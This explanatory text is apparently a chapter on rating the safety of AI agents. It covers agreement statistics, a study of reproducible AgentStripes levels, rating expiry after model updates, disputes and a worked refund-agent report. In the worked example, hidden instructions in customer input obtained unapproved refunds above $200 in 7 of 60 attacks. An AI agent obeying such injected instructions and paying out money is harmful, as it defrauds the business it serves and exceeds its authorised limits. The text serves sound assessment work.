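| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

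The assessors disagree on two requirements in both cases, but alpha is far lower in the first because two people who pass nearly everything would often agree by chance. Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance but depends less on how common each answer is. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) shows the same effect with real annotators, who answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. For that question, kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha, was 0.41, while AC1 was 0.85. An assessor should therefore report the share of requirements on which the ratings agree and the number of failures along with any coefficient.

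*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, requires reports on human-graded tests to state at least whether the graders agreed closely. For full credit, the report must include a suitable statistic, such as alpha. It should also flag any disagreement that matters for the conclusion, which is often more useful than the statistic. For example, two disagreements about the wording of customer messages matter much less than two about whether money left the account.

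High agreement doesn't show that a rating is correct, because the same design document can mislead both assessors.

### How stable were the AgentStripes levels?

Naik and colleagues measured how reproducible their own levels were, and had found no such measurement for other maturity models for agents. They selected 30 public GitHub repositories, each containing an agent that calls tools in a loop. The repositories were written mainly in Python and had at least 500 stars. They rated each release from its code and documentation, without using any runs, so the demonstration gate limited every release to two of the seven stripes.

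For each repository, software compiled a dossier of up to 90,000 characters. Three language-model judges rated each of the 40 capabilities. They saw a median of 11 files per repository, while the folders under assessment held a median of about 134, and they were told to abstain if a safeguard might be in a file they hadn't seen. The median became the final rating if at least two judges gave an acceptable one.

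Eighteen releases received a level: 17 received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 were undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two.

The researchers traced all 22 missing ratings that could affect a gate. In each case, the relevant material was in the release but not in the dossier. In 19 cases it was a code or data file. In the other three it was the README's instructions for running the agent, which came after the 6,000-character limit. A project's lower bound could therefore drop to zero stripes because its instructions came too late in the README.

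The researchers then compared the levels from different panels of judges:

| Comparison | Alpha for capabilities that both panels rated | Same final level |
|---|---|---|
| New panel, same dossier | 0.89 | 27 of 30 |
| New panel, same dossier (eight repositories judged twice) | 0.88 | 8 of 8 |
| Different panel and, for most repositories, a different dossier | 0.81 | 11 of 22 |

The two panels gave the same level to 11 of the 22 releases, which is no better than chance given how many releases each panel put at each level. Yet their ratings of individual capabilities agreed well, with an alpha of 0.81. This is possible because alpha is calculated only from capabilities that both panels could rate. If only one panel sees the file that sets an agent's step limit, the missing rating doesn't affect alpha, but the other panel's gate becomes undetermined and the level it assigns may drop. Reporting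 only the alpha would make these levels look much more reliable than they were.

Agreement also varied between capabilities. Alpha was below 0.667 for ten of the 40, including three that can keep an agent at a lower level. The lowest of these three was 0.22, for whether the agent reports its failures. Alpha was also low (0.50) for whether someone else can run the agent, but mostly because nearly everyone gave the same rating, as in the first column of the refund example. The judges did disagree about which agents fell short on reporting failures and on keeping untrusted text apart from instructions. This matters because nine of the one-stripe results depended on a single low safety rating.

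#### Which rules decided the levels

The gate thresholds affected the levels far more than the credits and severity weights did. Lowering the safety gate's threshold from 2 to 1 changed 13 of the 30 levels, and raising the threshold for the basics from 1 to 2 changed 9. Varying the thresholds together with everything else changed a median of 10 levels.

Naik and colleagues set these thresholds by their own judgement and haven't tested them against harm. A buyer who wants to question an AgentStripes level should therefore start with the thresholds and the dossier, because whether code gets a credit of 0.70 or 0.75 would rarely change the level.

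#### How far to trust the study

The researchers revised their software three times after seeing results from these repositories, and then revised the rules. One late change affected how missing gate ratings count. Under the earlier rules, no release had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the final rules, the lower bounds put nine releases at zero, 20 at one and one at two. The new rule is sensible because it stops missing evidence from raising a level, but the results come from a method that the researchers had adjusted to this sample and haven't yet tried on new agents.

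All the judges came from one model family, Claude Sonnet, and used the same prompt, so they may share mistakes, and no human rated anything. The 27 matches out of 30 could therefore overstate how often a different assessor would agree. Even without that problem, the result is compatible with 2% to 27% of levels changing. The original judges may also have opened files outside their dossiers, which the new panel couldn't do, so the 30-repository comparison changed slightly more than the panel.

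Most importantly, the study has no data on harm, so it can't show whether agents with two stripes cause fewer accidents than agents with one. The paper says any such statement would be unsupported. It proposes a larger study with human raters, judges from at least two providers, fault injection and attack tests, and estimates that measuring the agreement on levels with reasonable precision would take about 170 agents.

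The study's main result doesn't depend on solving these problems. Changing which files the judges saw changed half of the levels, so an assessor needs to keep the exact evidence behind a rating and let a second assessor work from it. If the second assessor also gathers new evidence, any difference between the ratings could come from the evidence or the judgement, so the assessors should compare what they saw before they argue about the criteria.

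### What to report with a level

Naik and colleagues write that "a bare stripe count is not a result". Their rules also require a report to give the range, with its lower end as the headline, the date, the versions of the method and the judges, the share of ratings at each evidence level, and whether the assessor was a first, second or third party. In line with these rules, they publish the 30 repositories' scores by name but leave out their levels, because another panel might assign different ones.

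A rating report should state whether its assessor has financial or governance ties to the company being rated, or a material commercial dependency on it, because the label "third party" doesn't show who paid for the assessment. The Future of Life Institute asks companies the same questions about their outside evaluators, and the Audit Cards checklist also recommends that reports answer them.

The institute's own index shows why a range is useful. Not all of its seven experts graded every domain, and each chose how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Z.ai scores 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If all seven experts had graded a domain and one of them had raised Alibaba Cloud's grade there from D− to D+, its overall score would have risen by about 0.014, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai. Confidentiality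 may protect the experts from pressure, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain without naming anyone.

The report should also separate what failed from what the assessor couldn't determine, as the next version of AgentStripes will do for missing evidence. This protects developers from gaps in the assessor's dossier and stops them from benefiting when a safeguard is absent.

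### When a rating should end

A rating describes the system the assessor examined. If the refund agent's developer releases version 4.3, nobody will have tested it, and even a small change to its instructions could affect how it responds to a persuasive customer. The agent may also change without the developer knowing, because another company supplies the model.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Facchini asked language models from five providers whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first round was in September 2025, and the next two were in September and October 2026.

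Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini called it by the same dated name and with identical prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared. The overall pattern of effects had clearly changed, although no single effect passed the study's strictest test. Facchini had no record from 2025 of which model had answered, so the study can't show what the provider changed.

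Replacement models also differed from the originals. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded startups would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

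These results show that an unchanged model name is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour, but they concern bias in investment decisions, so they don't show how quickly a refund safeguard fails. A provider may even serve a different model under the same name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, providers that had promised six months gave three.

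Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and having providers identify the exact version in every response. Brundage and colleagues want assurance to remain valid only while its assumptions hold, with an automatic downgrade after a material change. A yearly review date alone isn't enough because, as Gomez and colleagues warn, findings about leading AI systems can lose their relevance faster than internal auditors can revisit them.

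A developer that updates its agent every week would almost never have a valid rating if each update required a full assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different claims at different intervals and avoiding overreaction to small changes. For the refund agent, a new model should invalidate the results for requirements 1 to 5, which cover behaviour, but it doesn't affect whether the developer removes former staff's access. The assessor can suspend the overall level, repeat the affected tests and keep the other results until their own expiry dates.

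To catch unannounced changes, the assessor can keep a small set of attacks private and rerun them every week. A new failure would be a good reason to suspend the rating, but a clean result would be weaker evidence because a small set can easily miss a change.

### How a developer can dispute a rating

Assessors make mistakes, and the developer is often the first to notice. Naik and colleagues let a developer dispute any rating, and the report must include the dispute, the assessor's response and any resulting change. The report also names anyone who changes a result by hand and gives the reason.

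Suppose the refund agent's developer disputes two results from the random checks. The developer argues that store credit isn't a refund, so requirement 9 should be rated higher than 3. The assessment plan defined a refund as any transfer of value to a customer, so the rating stays at 3. The developer also produces a dated record for the week in which staff had supposedly forgotten to match payments to approvals. If the record is genuine, the assessor should raise requirement 15 from 4 to 5 and explain why.

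Developers have little reason to dispute ratings that are too high, so a dispute process mainly corrects ratings that are too low. An assessor can offset this by having someone recheck a random sample of undisputed ratings. If a dispute changes how the assessor interprets a criterion, the assessor also needs to recheck every other agent rated on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar precaution. When a company updated its safety framework during the assessment, the evaluators rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency.

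Under the AgentStripes rules, the assessor whose rating is disputed responds to the dispute. When a result decides the level, a second assessor should review the same evidence without knowing the first rating.

### The refund agent's level, reported twice

Suppose the dispute over requirement 15 fails because the record turns out to have been written afterwards. The assessor now has ratings for eleven requirements. The five behaviour requirements are each rated 2, and the ratings for the six randomly checked ones add up to 24. The other nine could each be anywhere from 0 to 5, so the average lies between 34/20 = 1.70 and 79/20 = 3.95. The gate limits the result to 2. If the scheme rounds down to whole levels, the agent is at level 1 or 2.

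The developer's website could truthfully report only the upper end and the assessor's status:

> Refund agent: up to level 2 of 5. Assessed by a third party.

The full statement contains much more:

| Item | Full statement |
|---|---|
| Level | 1, with a range of 1 to 2, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| System | Release 4.2, with the model, instructions and tools named in the assessment plan |
| Evidence | 5 of 20 requirements (25%) observed in test runs; 6 (30%) checked by the assessor against records; 9 (45%) reported only by the developer |
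| What failed | Hidden instructions obtained unapproved refunds above $200 in 7 of 60 attacks. The limit doesn't cover store credit, engineers skipped tests for urgent fixes, and staff missed one weekly check |
| Undetermined | Requirements 6, 7, 10, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20, including the payment check and the live shop's settings |
| Assessor | Third party, chosen by the developer, which paid a fixed fee and could not stop publication |
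| Agreement | A second assessor rated the eleven checked requirements from the same records, matched nine ratings and differed by one point on two; the range of levels stayed the same |
| Disputes | Two, on requirements 9 and 15; neither changed a rating |
| Date and expiry | 4 December 2026. The level lapses when the release, model, instructions or tools change, and on 4 December 2027 at the latest. The result for requirement 12 covers September to November 2026 only |

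A buyer who sees only the short version could easily conclude that an outsider had checked the whole agent, but nobody outside the company has seen the payment check that is supposed to stop unapproved refunds. The buyer might also think level 2 means that the safeguards are basic but work, when more than a tenth of the attacks obtained money. If the shop installs release 4.3, the level doesn't apply to its agent.

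The short version can also lead to a misleading comparison. Suppose a competing agent is at level 1 with no range, because an assessor checked all twenty requirements and found that it pays nothing above $200 without approval but keeps poor records. The shop might buy the refund agent because 2 is higher than 1, even though only the competitor resisted the attacks.
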